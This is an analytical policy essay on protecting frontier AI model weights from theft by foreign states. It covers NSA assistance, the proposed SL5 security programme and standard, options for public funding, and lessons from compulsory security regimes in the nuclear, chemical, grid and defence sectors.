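A company that wants the NSA's help has to show the agency where its defences are weak. But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, and it can use software flaws that nobody else knows about to do so. When an American agency discovers such a flaw, officials weigh whether to tell the manufacturer or keep it for espionage. If a red team found one in equipment that an AI company and a foreign government both used, the company would want it repaired quickly, but the agency would have a reason to keep it secret.

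The NSA is also beginning to evaluate the companies' products. It has a central role in the government's voluntary programme for testing models, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that it wanted to see every model. A company may wonder whether weaknesses it reveals to the NSA's defenders will later count against it with the NSA's evaluators. The public text of the memorandum has no rule about who inside the government may see what a company discloses, or for what purpose they may see it.

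Government help with staff vetting could also become compulsory. The Straits Times carried a report that officials were considering mandatory security clearances for sensitive cryptography work with AI. A company that had already arranged voluntary clearances for its researchers would find it easy to comply, but harder to argue that such a rule was impractical.

Companies still have good reasons to accept the help. Defence contractors have worked with the NSA's cybersecurity staff for years. Britain put its National Cyber Security Centre inside GCHQ because people who break into networks know a great deal about how to defend them. The NSA, like the companies, has a strong interest in keeping American models out of Chinese hands. A company that refuses help still has to defend itself against foreign intelligence services, with only public information about them.

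The government could reduce much of the remaining risk by writing rules. These could restrict test findings to the company and the testers, require prompt repair of any flaw that a red team finds, and separate the people who defend companies from those who evaluate their models. A civilian agency could act as the go-between, as in RAND's tearline example, and remove companies' names before the intelligence agencies see the reports. These steps would not remove every doubt about whether the government can keep secrets. Nextgov, a news site that covers federal technology, reported in November 2026 that hackers had broken into an unclassified intelligence system belonging to the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

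Companies that sell to the government have a further worry, because in the same memorandum the president told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his AI policy. Under that policy, suppliers must not be able to switch off or secretly change an AI system the military depends on. A company in a dispute over such terms could lose its contracts while the NSA is helping to defend its network. The memorandum allows agencies to make exceptions for "threat intelligence sharing", but for no more than a year at a time.

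## Paying for the highest level of security: the proposed national programme

A company that accepts all the help the NSA offers still has to pay for chips, buildings and guards. At SL5, the highest level on RAND's scale, these cost a lot, and some of the equipment does not exist yet. The most detailed plan for sharing the cost is Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay IFP published in 2025. It proposes a national effort over two to three years, led by the White House's National Security Council and Office of Science and Technology Policy.

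Nevo's aim is "optionality". The United States would develop the tools for SL5 now without obliging anyone to use them, so that companies or agencies could adopt them quickly if a model proved strategically important. He argued that if American security depended tomorrow on protecting AI from a leading state, the country would be years from being able to do it. He also expects attackers to adopt AI tools faster than defenders, who have to evaluate and approve new software before installing it.

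### The five parts of the sprint

| Part | Main projects | Bodies responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Ways to audit AI companies' code; rewriting of insecure code; proofs that programs behave as intended | NSA and CISA; DARPA, the US military's research agency |
| Hardware | Chips that resist tampering; laboratories for attacking AI hardware; a map of the supply chain | National Science Foundation and DARPA; CISA or CAISI; the Commerce Department's export-control bureau |
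| Personnel | Staff screening; tighter access to weights and research; protection for threatened employees | CISA, with CAISI and the agency that handles security clearances |
| Facilities | A feasibility study, small prototypes, then full-scale secure data centres | CAISI and the Departments of War and Energy |
| Cross-asset support | Quarterly test attacks; intelligence work devoted to threats against AI | NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA; other intelligence agencies |

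Nevo gave a cost only for the full-scale facilities, "tens of billions", and set no separate deadline for any part of the programme. He thought each project was worth doing even if the White House never coordinated them all.

A leading company's code can run to billions of lines, far more than any team can read, so the NSA and CISA would share techniques for searching it for weaknesses. DARPA would build on TRACTOR, a programme that translates old C code into Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors. It would also fund formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program cannot do certain things. Few engineers can do this today, so Nevo wants tools that engineers can use without specialist training.

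The government could save companies time on hardware by sharing its methods of making equipment hard to tamper with, some of which it has kept to itself. Nevo proposed that agencies license or release this technology, and that small-business research grants help chip designers adopt it. The Commerce Department would trace components from the factory to the data centre, including the shipping routes on which someone could alter them. The government might also keep a reserve of critical parts, as it does with oil.

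The personnel projects need legal changes more than money. Nevo pointed to the nuclear industry as a precedent for screening that ordinary employment law might not allow.

Facilities account for almost all the known cost. The feasibility study would examine whether existing government or commercial sites could be converted. The prototypes would run finished models for government customers but not train new ones. They could also take in a model whose importance became clear only after training. The government would own the full-scale centres, and partnerships with companies would operate them, much as contractors run the Energy Department's national laboratories.

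Building in stages limits the cost of a mistake. Suppose, with invented figures, that a full facility costs $30 billion, a prototype costs $1 billion, and the prototype has a one-in-three chance of exposing a fatal flaw in the design. Spending $1 billion on the prototype first would avoid an expected waste of $10 billion. It would also delay the full facility, which is a problem for a plan meant to take two or three years. Gekker and colleagues estimate that reaching SL5 would take at least five years, even with active government support, so the sprint is more likely to produce designs, tools and a prototype than a working national facility.

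In the quarterly test attacks, government teams would use software flaws unknown to the manufacturer, physical break-ins and real employee credentials. CISA's test of a single federal agency took eight months, so these exercises would have to be much shorter or overlap. Nevo would also require companies to promptly fix any critical problems the tests reveal, which adds some compulsion to a programme that otherwise offers help.

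### A standard for SL5

RAND's definition of SL5 specifies which attacker to stop but not how. In March 2026, the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group hosted by the Institute for Security and Technology, produced the first version of a plan for doing so, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). It contains 43 controls, or individual requirements, in ten families. Nearly half of the controls concern the supply chain or the protection of networks and hardware.

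The standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls that many federal contractors already have to follow. An overlay keeps the catalogue's wording, fills in the blanks and adds instructions. NIST's control on dual authorisation, for instance, requires two people to approve sensitive commands but leaves each organisation to choose the commands. The task force added a requirement that, for operations on weights, at least one of the two people must hold the highest of five staff sensitivity levels.

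The physical design is based on the sealed rooms in which intelligence agencies handle secrets. A "Red Zone" has a continuous shell of walls, floor and ceiling, entrances with interlocking doors, no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety codes require them. Inside the zone, the weights are kept in a "Weight Enclave", a separate network confined to one building. Its cabinets must weaken escaping radio signals by 100 decibels, to a ten-billionth of their power, because a skilled attacker can reconstruct information from the emissions of electronic equipment.

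The task force wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so the first version covers only what takes years to prepare. Chip designers must add security features before a design goes to the factory, so a customer who asks later has to wait for the next generation. Builders cannot easily add shielding to a data centre that is already running. Companies also need time to recruit and screen the few people allowed to handle weights, and must screen them again every 13 months. The Institute for Security and Technology hopes that a company with these preparations in place could switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to.

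Private companies cannot buy some of what the standard calls for. Only the government and its contractors can get the NSA's best encryption devices or use its programme of trusted chip factories. Private screeners cannot use intelligence files, and the task force accepted that adequate vetting may need new legal powers. Under the first version, companies would certify their own secure rooms, and whether that gives any real assurance is one of the task force's open questions.

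The commercial cost may be greater than the construction cost. The SL5 network has no outside connections and no publicly accessible parts, so there is no obvious way to run a public chatbot from inside it. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, asked whether companies could keep serving models at SL5. Enclaves in different buildings may not connect directly either, which is a problem for a company that trains one model across several sites.

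The government has begun related work on standards. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and NIST (2026) held a workshop in July whose agenda listed the SL5 overlay beside a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from CAISI. Guo and Tomlinson's NIST draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), followed days later and covered threats to AI data centres and gaps in their protection. The law firm Wiley warned clients in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* that the final text might end up in federal purchasing requirements. The overlay method has outside support too. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that current data centre standards rarely deal adequately with radio emissions outside classified sites, and recommended starting from a proven baseline such as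 NIST's.

### Confidential computing

Companies can encrypt weights in storage and while they travel across a network. But a chip ordinarily has to decrypt the weights to use them, and whoever controls the surrounding computer can then copy them from memory. Confidential computing prevents this by processing the weights in a sealed part of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, that the rest of the machine cannot read.

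AI models run on accelerators, chips specialised for their mathematics. Each is attached to a host, an ordinary computer that feeds it data. Under the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer embeds a secret key in the accelerator, which gives the chip an identity that others cannot forge.
2. When the accelerator starts, it rejects any built-in software that the manufacturer has not signed, and it records what it has loaded.
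3. It signs this record with its key and sends it to the system that holds the weights. This step, called attestation, proves that the chip is genuine and runs approved software.
4. If the record is correct, the other system sends the weights in encrypted form. The accelerator blocks the host from the relevant memory and only then decrypts them.
5. The accelerator encrypts its results before it lets the host back in.

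An intruder who has taken over the host, or a dishonest administrator at a cloud company, sees only encrypted data. The accelerators also encrypt the data they send each other, because a large model runs on many chips and someone could tap the cables between them.

Several weaknesses remain. The numbers are unencrypted inside the computing cores, so an attacker who has the chip in a laboratory might read them there. The standard therefore calls for tamper protection, which may include erasing the data when the chip detects an intrusion. A compromised host could also request a series of permitted operations, each harmless alone, that together reveal the weights. One defence is a chip that accepts operations only in an approved order. The task force does not know whether this is practical for training and research, or whether suitable accelerators will be ready in time.

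Simpler forms are already on the market. Amazon, Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell parts of the technology, and Gekker and colleagues describe joint projects by Microsoft and OpenAI and by Amazon and Anthropic to use it for serving models. These companies have a commercial reason to continue, because customers in regulated industries want proof that an AI company's staff cannot read their data. Using the technology for training has received less attention, and there is no common format for attestation across different makers' chips. Public money would probably add more if spent on training, a common attestation format and resistance to physical attack than on another system for serving models.

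### Limiting how fast data can leave

Confidential computing stops people from reading the weights. The standard also requires a hardware cap on outgoing data, like RAND's at SL4, in case someone reads them anyway. Even an intruder who controls every computer inside the enclave cannot change the cap with software.

The task force has not chosen a rate, so the rates below are illustrative. They assume a one-terabyte file and four bytes of text per token.

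| Outgoing rate | Time to remove one terabyte | Tokens the link can carry each second |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 gigabytes a second (a fast link without a cap) | 13 minutes | 312 million |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | 250,000 |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days | 25,000 |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 3.2 years | 2,500 |

An attacker can shorten these times by storing each weight with a quarter of the usual precision, which cuts 11.6 days to 2.9 but lowers the quality of the stolen model. But if the attacker has to keep the stolen data to a twentieth of normal traffic to avoid notice, 2.9 days becomes 58.

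The table also shows why a popular service is hard to protect. A company that produces ten million tokens a second must send out 40 megabytes a second, and at that rate an attacker could steal a terabyte of weights in seven hours. The company could divide the work among 100 enclaves, each with its own copy of the weights and a cap of 400 kilobytes a second. Stealing the weights from one enclave would then take 29 days. But an attacker who had compromised all 100 could take a different hundredth from each and still finish in seven hours, so the enclaves would have to be hard to compromise together.

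Another solution is to send less data out of the enclave. Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* suggests discarding it inside the enclave. If reasoning made up nine-tenths of the text, the company could cut its cap to a tenth and still serve the same customers. Transfers too large for the cap would go out on encrypted disks under guard.

A cap does nothing for algorithmic insights, since at one megabyte a second a kilobyte of code leaves in a thousandth of a second.

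### How experts ranked the options

Nevo's plan reflects one author's judgement. The 2026 agenda by Gekker and colleagues draws on more people and is the nearest thing the field has to a collective ranking. They began with a list of 60 possible projects and interviews with five of the 30 experts they invited. Fourteen workshop participants (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) then added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated how much work each project would take, and two researchers counted the existing efforts they could find.

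The researchers converted the importance ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them. They then calculated

cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

The workshop ranked public-private partnerships for large security investments sixth for importance, with a score of 38.5, behind priorities such as a national strategy to deter theft and the sharing of threat intelligence. Their cost-effectiveness score was 0.17, well outside the top ten. An online collection of security resources ranked first for cost-effectiveness, at 2.29, but scored only 8.75 for importance.

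One changed vote could have moved partnerships from sixth place to fourth or out of the top ten. Under the conversion, a participant who changes a 4 to a 5 adds 90 points to the total, which raises the average across the 14 voters by more than six points. It is safer to conclude that the participants thought partnerships very important than to rely on the exact rank.

The low cost-effectiveness score is also only weak evidence against a national programme. "Cost" here includes difficulty and coordination as well as money. The formula gives a new project the same share of the credit as each existing one, so a fifth group working on a problem is credited with a fifth of the benefit. That is reasonable for another training course but makes little sense for a multibillion-dollar data centre, which might achieve what none of the smaller efforts could. The ranking is more useful to someone with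 a small budget, for whom red-team specifications or incident plans are probably the best place to start.

Commercial interests could have influenced the list. Three of the authors work for Irregular, a security-testing company that helped design the interviews and the workshop. Two of them co-founded the firm and hold equity in it, and the paper lists partnerships among the recommendations that could expand the firm's market. Another author, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, which sells tools for monitoring AI agents, and the recommendations also cover such monitoring. The RAND authors had no such stake, but the paper suggests RAND as a neutral body to convene government and industry on standards. Nevo is one of the two senior authors, so the agenda gives his proposal only limited independent support.

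### Ways of spending public money

Besides joint research and secure buildings, Gekker and colleagues mention direct funding, tax incentives and purchase commitments as ways to share the cost. They do not compare these options in detail, although the differences between them matter.

| Form | What the public pays for | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Part of one company's security bill | Officials can direct it to a particular gap | The company may have paid anyway |
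| Tax relief | A share of all qualifying spending | Officials need not choose among companies | It rewards spending, whether or not security improves |
| Purchase commitment | AI services from suppliers that reach a verified level | The public pays only for results | The contract may be too small to justify the cost |
| Shared research | Tools and designs that many companies can use | It pays for work no single company would fund | Companies may not adopt the results |
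| Shared facility | A secure building and its protection | Companies can use what they could not build alone | It is expensive and makes an obvious target |

Tax relief is also a poor fit for young companies that make a loss, because they owe little or no tax on profits. A deduction is worth nothing to them for now unless the government pays out the unused relief in cash. An inspector would also struggle to separate security spending from ordinary spending, since a new data centre needs walls and guards whether or not it holds model weights.

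The effect of purchase commitments depends on how much the government buys. According to Nevo, the value of AI-related federal contracts grew by almost 1,200% in the year to August 2023, to $4.6 billion. A company that earns a 20% margin on a $1 billion contract would spend at most $200 million on security to win it. That may be enough to move a supplier from SL3 to SL4, but it is unlikely to be enough for SL5 if SL5 costs close to a third of a company's budget, as Ladish guessed.

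Some incentives don't appear in a government budget. In *Security*, Thiergart suggested cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations for companies that reach a given security level. AI companies badly want power and quick construction, so the offer could be persuasive. But other people would pay higher electricity bills or bear the risks of a large building that was exempt from the usual checks.

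Shared research best keeps options open, because a tested design for a tamper-resistant chip stays useful even if nobody needs SL5 for several years. Shared facilities would provide stronger protection but commit the public for much longer. Gekker and colleagues report that successful partnerships often run for more than twenty years. They also caution that earlier partnerships mostly dealt with technology the government itself was developing, which let it build in security from the start. Frontier AI models belong to private companies, which could leave the partnership.

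### Should taxpayers pay?

Frontier AI companies are among the best-funded firms in the world, and their model weights are the product of billions of dollars of private research, so a voter may fairly ask why the public should pay to protect them. The usual answer is that a theft could also harm people outside the company. That justifies making sure the protection gets built, but the government could do this by requiring the companies to pay for it. Their wealth is therefore a good argument for preferring requirements to grants. It is a much weaker argument against public spending on things the companies cannot buy, such as counterintelligence, classified methods of resisting tampering and vetting staff against intelligence files.

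A subsidy may also replace money that a company would have spent anyway, as more than a third of the subsidy did in the earlier worked example. The government can reduce this waste by paying only for protection beyond what companies would buy alone. Gekker and colleagues estimate that private investment could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years, so a sensible rule would leave those levels to the companies. Even then, a company that expects a grant for SL5 has a reason to postpone the early work. Paying for open research avoids most of this problem, unless the research duplicates what companies already do, as some work on confidential computing might.

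The concern that the programme would favour incumbents is harder to answer. A national facility would have few places, and the first would probably go to the largest developers. Those companies also help to shape the rules, since the SL5 Task Force includes decision-makers from AI laboratories, data centre operators and chip suppliers. Their knowledge is indispensable, but a design that suits their budgets could become a requirement that smaller competitors cannot afford to meet. To limit this advantage, the government could publish the research, open the facility to any company whose model crosses a stated danger threshold, and charge large users more. Helping only the leading companies would also be poor security, because a thief who could not steal the best model could steal a slightly weaker one from a less protected company.

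On balance, the case for public money is good for research, prototypes and help that only the state can give, but much weaker for general grants to large developers. For full-scale facilities, the case depends on numbers nobody has yet. If a facility costs $30 billion, and there is a 10% chance that the country will need it before private efforts could provide the same protection, it has to prevent more than $300 billion of harm in that event to be worth building. A successful attack on the most capable models might do that much damage, but the government should carry out a feasibility study before deciding whether to build.

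### What governments have appropriated

It is unclear how much public money has gone towards SL5. Nevo's "tens of billions" is an estimate of how much is needed. The tasks in the presidential memorandum of June 2026 depend on funding from Congress, and the NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson is guidance rather than funding. The firmest figures are the early budgets of the American and British testing institutes, whose main work is not preventing theft.

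The true total for protecting AI systems could be much larger. DARPA was already running TRACTOR and its formal verification work before Nevo proposed extending them, and both could benefit AI companies without appearing in any AI security budget. Intelligence agencies keep the details of their spending secret, so outsiders could not see what they spend on counterintelligence for AI companies.

The US Congress can also approve a programme without funding it, because an authorisation act sets policy and permits spending, but a separate appropriations act supplies the money. Gekker and colleagues cite security requirements for military AI suppliers from a Senate defence authorisation bill for 2026. These would make security a condition of selling to the military, and suppliers would bear the cost unless they could recover it through their prices.

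## Compulsory security in the nuclear, chemical, electricity and defence industries

American law compels many companies to guard things that could hurt people if stolen or sabotaged. Such rules have covered nuclear reactors, chemical plants, the electricity grid and firms that hold military information. These industries offer the best available evidence of what happens when a government tells private companies how to protect their property.

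The fullest comparison is the 2025 RAND study by Mitch and colleagues, who examined eight sets of American rules (seven by their own count). They compared who writes the rules, who checks that companies follow them and what happens to companies that don't. They could not say which regime produces the best security, because too little is public about how well the companies' security performs. Their evidence mostly shows whether companies complied, and a company can comply and still lose its secrets. Political bargains also shaped each regime, so a feature that looks like good design may only have been a compromise.

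### Reactors and chemical plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has unusually strong power over the companies it regulates. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as amended, a company needs a licence to run a nuclear power plant, and the commission can change, suspend or withdraw the licence if the plant breaks the rules. A reactor owner cannot avoid these rules by finding other customers, as a software firm can if it dislikes the Pentagon's security terms.

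Operators have to report performance figures and any event that could compromise security. The commission uses these reports to decide where to send inspectors, and publishes violations and fines on its website. Before adopting a rule that would cost operators money, it estimates the costs and benefits. Mitch and colleagues describe no serious failing in this regime, but they had no measure of its success.

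Chemical sites vary more than reactors, so the government let each site choose how to meet its security goals. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards applied to sites that held more than a set quantity of dangerous chemicals. More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of one of these sites. The government set 18 goals, such as deterring theft and controlling access. Managers assessed their site's weaknesses and wrote a security plan, and inspectors worked through it with them. A university that kept dangerous chemicals in one laboratory could control access to that building and leave the rest of the campus open.

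Congress passed a new law authorising the programme in 2014, but that authority expired in 2023. CISA, which ran the programme, could no longer enforce its standards, even though the chemicals were as dangerous as before. A similar lapse would be especially damaging for AI security at SL5, because few companies would begin years of preparation to comply with a rule that might expire before they finished.

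### The electricity grid

Electricity companies tried voluntary rules for decades. In 1965 a power failure that began in Ontario cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. The government recommended voluntary reliability measures, and the industry set up the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to oversee them. Utilities share power when demand is high, so one careless company can endanger the others. Some companies still did not fully follow the standards, and NERC had no legal power to enforce them.

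After the largest blackout in the grid's history, in 2003, Congress gave NERC the enforcement power it had asked for in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The industry still drafts the standards, but they become binding once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them, and NERC can penalise companies that break them.

In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the grid's mandatory cybersecurity standards did not fully cover the practices recommended by a leading standards organisation. Both blackouts were accidents, so the electricity case is better evidence about getting companies to follow common rules than about keeping out a hostile state.

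### Defence contractors

Companies that handle classified information for the US government work under the National Industrial Security Program, which a presidential order established in 1993. Its exact procedures leave little to the company's judgement. The government can withdraw a company's clearance, which ends its classified work, and people who deliberately mishandle secrets can go to prison. One security manager told Mitch and colleagues that the exact wording made the rules easier to follow.

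Far more contractors hold information that is sensitive but not classified. A standard clause in their contracts obliges them to protect it, which for most means meeting 110 requirements written by NIST. At first the Pentagon let contractors declare that they complied. In 2019 its inspector general audited a sample of them and found that they did not consistently have the required controls in place. Some lacked multifactor authentication, which belongs to the lowest level of RAND's scale.

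The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which many contractors would have to pass an outside assessment. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, Congress had wanted a framework by February 2020, and the Pentagon published an interim rule that September and announced a redesign in November 2021. The final contract rule was published in September 2025, five years after the interim rule (Federal Register, 2025). The first phase began two months later and relied mostly on contractors assessing themselves. Outside assessments were to follow on 10 November 2026.

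On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended that second phase. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) says the programme had created "prohibitive compliance costs" and was driving innovative companies out of defence work. Faegre Drinker's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Third-Party Audit Requirements* (2026) quotes the department as calling the programme "structurally incompatible" with its need to expand the supplier base quickly. *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that contracting officers also had to remove the outside assessments from existing contracts.

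The security requirements stayed in force, so the dispute is about who checks compliance. For now, the Department of War relies on contractors' own assessments and a small number done by government teams. A contractor assesses itself against the 110 requirements every three years and confirms each year that it still complies. One that falls short may get a conditional pass, but has 180 days to meet the remaining requirements.

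The costs that firms complained about were substantial. The US Small Business Administration estimated that outside certification could cost a small firm about $593,800, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Assessors were also scarce. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported that there were around 100 and that experts thought thousands were needed. If 30,000 contractors (an invented figure) each needed an assessment every three years, each of those 100 assessors would have to complete about two a week.

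More than half of the roughly 1,100 responses to the Pentagon's consultation supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). But contractors pay for the assessments, so their support is weak evidence about whether the assessments improve security. Arrington (2026), a former Pentagon information chief, argued in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* that this was no time to loosen the standard. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and so has an interest in the outcome, told the Pentagon that contractors' self-assessment had already failed. MITRE (2024), a nonprofit that has undergone many government assessments, had earlier called independent, in-person audits "a fundamental necessity".

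The 2019 audit is stronger evidence than any of these opinions, and it supports the critics of the pause. The Pentagon's best argument came from its information chief, Kirsten Davies, who said that the programme concentrated too much on a company's condition at a single point in time. A contractor can pass an assessment in March and make a serious mistake in April. That supports adding continuous monitoring, but it doesn't obviously support going back to self-assessment. By late October the reform task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

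Contractors that give false assurances still risk legal action. *AI Supply Chain and Security*, by the law firm Freshfields, reports that throughout 2025 the Justice Department reached settlements with companies that had accepted cybersecurity terms without doing the work they required. The firm's lawyers expect the same to happen to AI suppliers.

### Four things a regime needs

Mitch and colleagues concluded that a regime needs capable leadership, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and a way to enforce it. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and security gaps were more common.

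Capable leadership requires legal powers, expertise and enough staff. The American health-data rules, known as HIPAA, cover more than a million healthcare providers, insurers and related organisations. Between 2010 and 2023, the office that enforces them lost 30% of its investigators, even as complaints and breaches rose sharply. At one point it had 60 investigators, or about one for every 17,000 organisations. FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal agencies, had a similar problem, and its approvals took so long that some agencies used services without them.

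Requirements can be exact instructions, such as how to encrypt a file, or goals that companies meet in their own way. It is easier to check whether companies have followed exact instructions, but goals suit companies that differ from one another and should go out of date more slowly. Companies still need up-to-date guidance on how to meet those goals. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office found that the Department of Homeland Security had not reviewed or updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical sites in more than ten years, and some operators said it no longer applied to their sites.

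Self-assessment was the weakest form of verification in the study. Health regulators relied on it in the early years of HIPAA, and when they began auditing a sample of organisations, they found that many lacked basic safeguards. Outside checks can also fail. The payment-card industry requires automated scans of its members' networks. When researchers tested the scanning tools, some did not reliably detect known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses had received certificates.

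Before 2005, NERC could identify a company that ignored the grid standards but could not penalise it. Regulators that can impose penalties usually give a company a deadline to fix the problem and reserve fines for serious, repeated or wilful violations. Some also rely on public embarrassment. The US health department, for example, publishes a list, which the industry calls the "wall of shame", of data breaches affecting more than 500 people.

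### Three designs for AI

Mitch and colleagues used these cases to draft three illustrative regimes for AI companies, without recommending one over the others. In their view, the choice depends mainly on how dangerous policymakers think the models are and how much they trust the market.

| | Binding standards by statute | Authorisation for federal use | Industry certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of general-purpose models, in three tiers | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Companies that choose to join |
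| Who sets the rules | A new institute in the Commerce Department, built from CAISI | An extension of FedRAMP | A consortium of AI companies and security experts |
| Who checks | Government inspectors and red teams | Accredited private assessors | Private auditors accredited by the consortium |
| Protection sought | SL3 for all, up to SL4 for the riskiest | From SL1–3 up to SL5, depending on the data | Whatever the members agree |
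| Heaviest penalty | Large fines and a halt to training or deployment | Loss of federal business | Loss of the certificate, with public notice |

Only the statutory design would be compulsory. It would need a new act of Congress, whereas the White House could start the federal authorisation scheme with a policy memorandum and a change to purchasing rules. An authorisation would last for a set period, perhaps two years, and the company would have to report incidents and be reassessed after major changes to its model.

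The researchers rate the statutory design highest for security and say it would defend against states, but its strictest standards aim only for SL3 and SL4. The federal authorisation scheme would require SL5 from a company whose model handles secret or top-secret data. By RAND's definitions, the statute would therefore stop the ordinary operations of leading intelligence services but not their top-priority ones. A legislature mainly concerned about top-priority operations would have to set a higher standard than the draft does.

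Industry certification binds companies the least, because they can choose not to join. A company that joined would agree to accept the consortium's findings and could take disputes to a neutral panel. Card companies can enforce their rules by refusing to handle a shop's payments, but no AI consortium has a comparable sanction. The main advantage of certification is expertise, because engineers who run these systems may know which measures stop intruders and which only cost money.

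### One company under the statutory design

Suppose a company called Larch plans to train a model with one trillion parameters (the learned numbers) on 50 trillion tokens of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so Larch will need about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It registers the model through the institute's secure portal and states the estimated computing power, the type of model and where the computers are. The draft by Mitch and colleagues places any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in the highest of three risk tiers.

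Larch then assesses the weaknesses in its systems, buildings, staff practices and suppliers, and writes a security plan. Part of the plan describes the fixed controls that every covered company must have. The rest explains how Larch will achieve certain results, such as preventing a foreign state from copying the weights. The institute reviews the plan and sends inspectors, who interview engineers and executives and compare the plan with what people actually do.

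After approval, Larch must report any serious incident within 72 hours, submit the results of regular network scans and send a summary of its risks every quarter. Its employees can report violations confidentially. Government red teams, probably from the NSA or CISA, test its defences from time to time.

One of these teams finds a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected server. The institute treats this as a critical failure and gives Larch a corrective action plan with a 30-day deadline. Compliance officers would check in monthly, which seems too infrequent for such a short deadline. If Larch fixes the problem in time, it pays nothing.

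Suppose Larch misses the deadline. For a critical violation, the draft suggests a fine that starts at $10 million and grows by perhaps $5 million a day, with total fines capped at around 2% of annual revenue. If Larch earns $6 billion a year, it reaches the $120 million cap after 22 days. If proper security would cost $300 million, paying the fine is cheaper.

The institute can also publish the violation. The more serious threat is that it can stop Larch from training or releasing models until the company fixes the problem. A halt could cost a company far more than $120 million if a competitor releases a better model in the meantime. But regulators may hesitate to use such a severe power, especially against a company whose models the government relies on.

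A revenue cap also works poorly for young AI companies. A company with $50 million in revenue and billions from investors could be fined at most $1 million, even if its model was as dangerous as Larch's. European data-protection law avoids this by setting the maximum fine at 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is greater.

### Security terms in military AI contracts

Congress has already chosen to use contracts to secure the AI that the military buys, through the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold point out that this act is one of the few bills Congress has to pass every year. It contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI, many aimed at speeding up its adoption. The provision on supplier security was section 1627 in the draft described by GovWin IQ's *Cybersecurity Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, and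 became law on 18 December 2025 as section 1513.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), available in full in AGORA's database of AI laws, requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI systems it acquires and then change its contract rules so that suppliers have to follow it. The rules will apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host these systems, including cloud providers. They cover model weights, source code, training data and details of the methods used to develop a system. The strictest requirements, for the most capable models, must give protection similar to that of national security systems, the networks that carry the government's military and intelligence secrets.

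A frontier company's newest model could still fall outside the rules. They apply to systems the Pentagon has acquired and to the components behind them, and a company may use a stronger model internally for months before selling it. Suppliers could also decline military work if the terms were too burdensome. Congress told the Pentagon to consider this sort of problem, and in particular to weigh each requirement's benefits against how much it would slow AI development.

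The law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* notes that Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. The Pentagon only had to update Congress on its progress by 16 June 2026. The Washington Examiner commentary *Binders won’t stop bullets* discussed the provision after that date, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. A related section, 1512, requires a department-wide policy for securing the AI that the military uses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Another Washington Examiner commentary, *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, reported that a review under that section was due by 31 August.

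The suspension of outside assessments in July made the task harder, because Congress had told the Pentagon to base the AI framework, as far as feasible, on existing schemes such as CMMC, which was now under review. CMMC also took almost six years to get from the act that called for it to the first contracts that included it. At that pace, AI suppliers would first sign contracts under the new rules in late 2031, two or three years after the SL5 Task Force wants the highest level of protection to be available.

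Congress may add to these duties before then. A House Armed Services Committee draft of the act for fiscal 2027, the *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*, includes a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

### Objections to mandates

Security experts often complain that mandates encourage box-ticking, where a company works through the list, passes its inspection and stops thinking about how someone might break in. This is a serious problem against a leading intelligence service, which needs only one gap that the list missed. It matters less at the lower levels, where the list contains most of what a company needs and the usual failure is not following it. The contractors without multifactor authentication, for example, would have been safer if they had complied with the requirement. At the higher levels, test attacks are a better check than documents because a red team can exploit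 a weakness that no rule mentions.

Officials may also know too little about AI to write sensible rules. Gekker and colleagues give this some support, since their experts rated audit protocols for AI companies seventh among the field's most important tasks, which suggests that good ones do not exist yet. But much of what protects a model is ordinary security, such as locks, access controls and staff checks, which the government has long experience with. The government also knows more than the companies about foreign spies. The shortage of assessors that delayed CMMC should be less severe here because there are only a handful of frontier companies to inspect, though the institute would still have to compete with them for staff.

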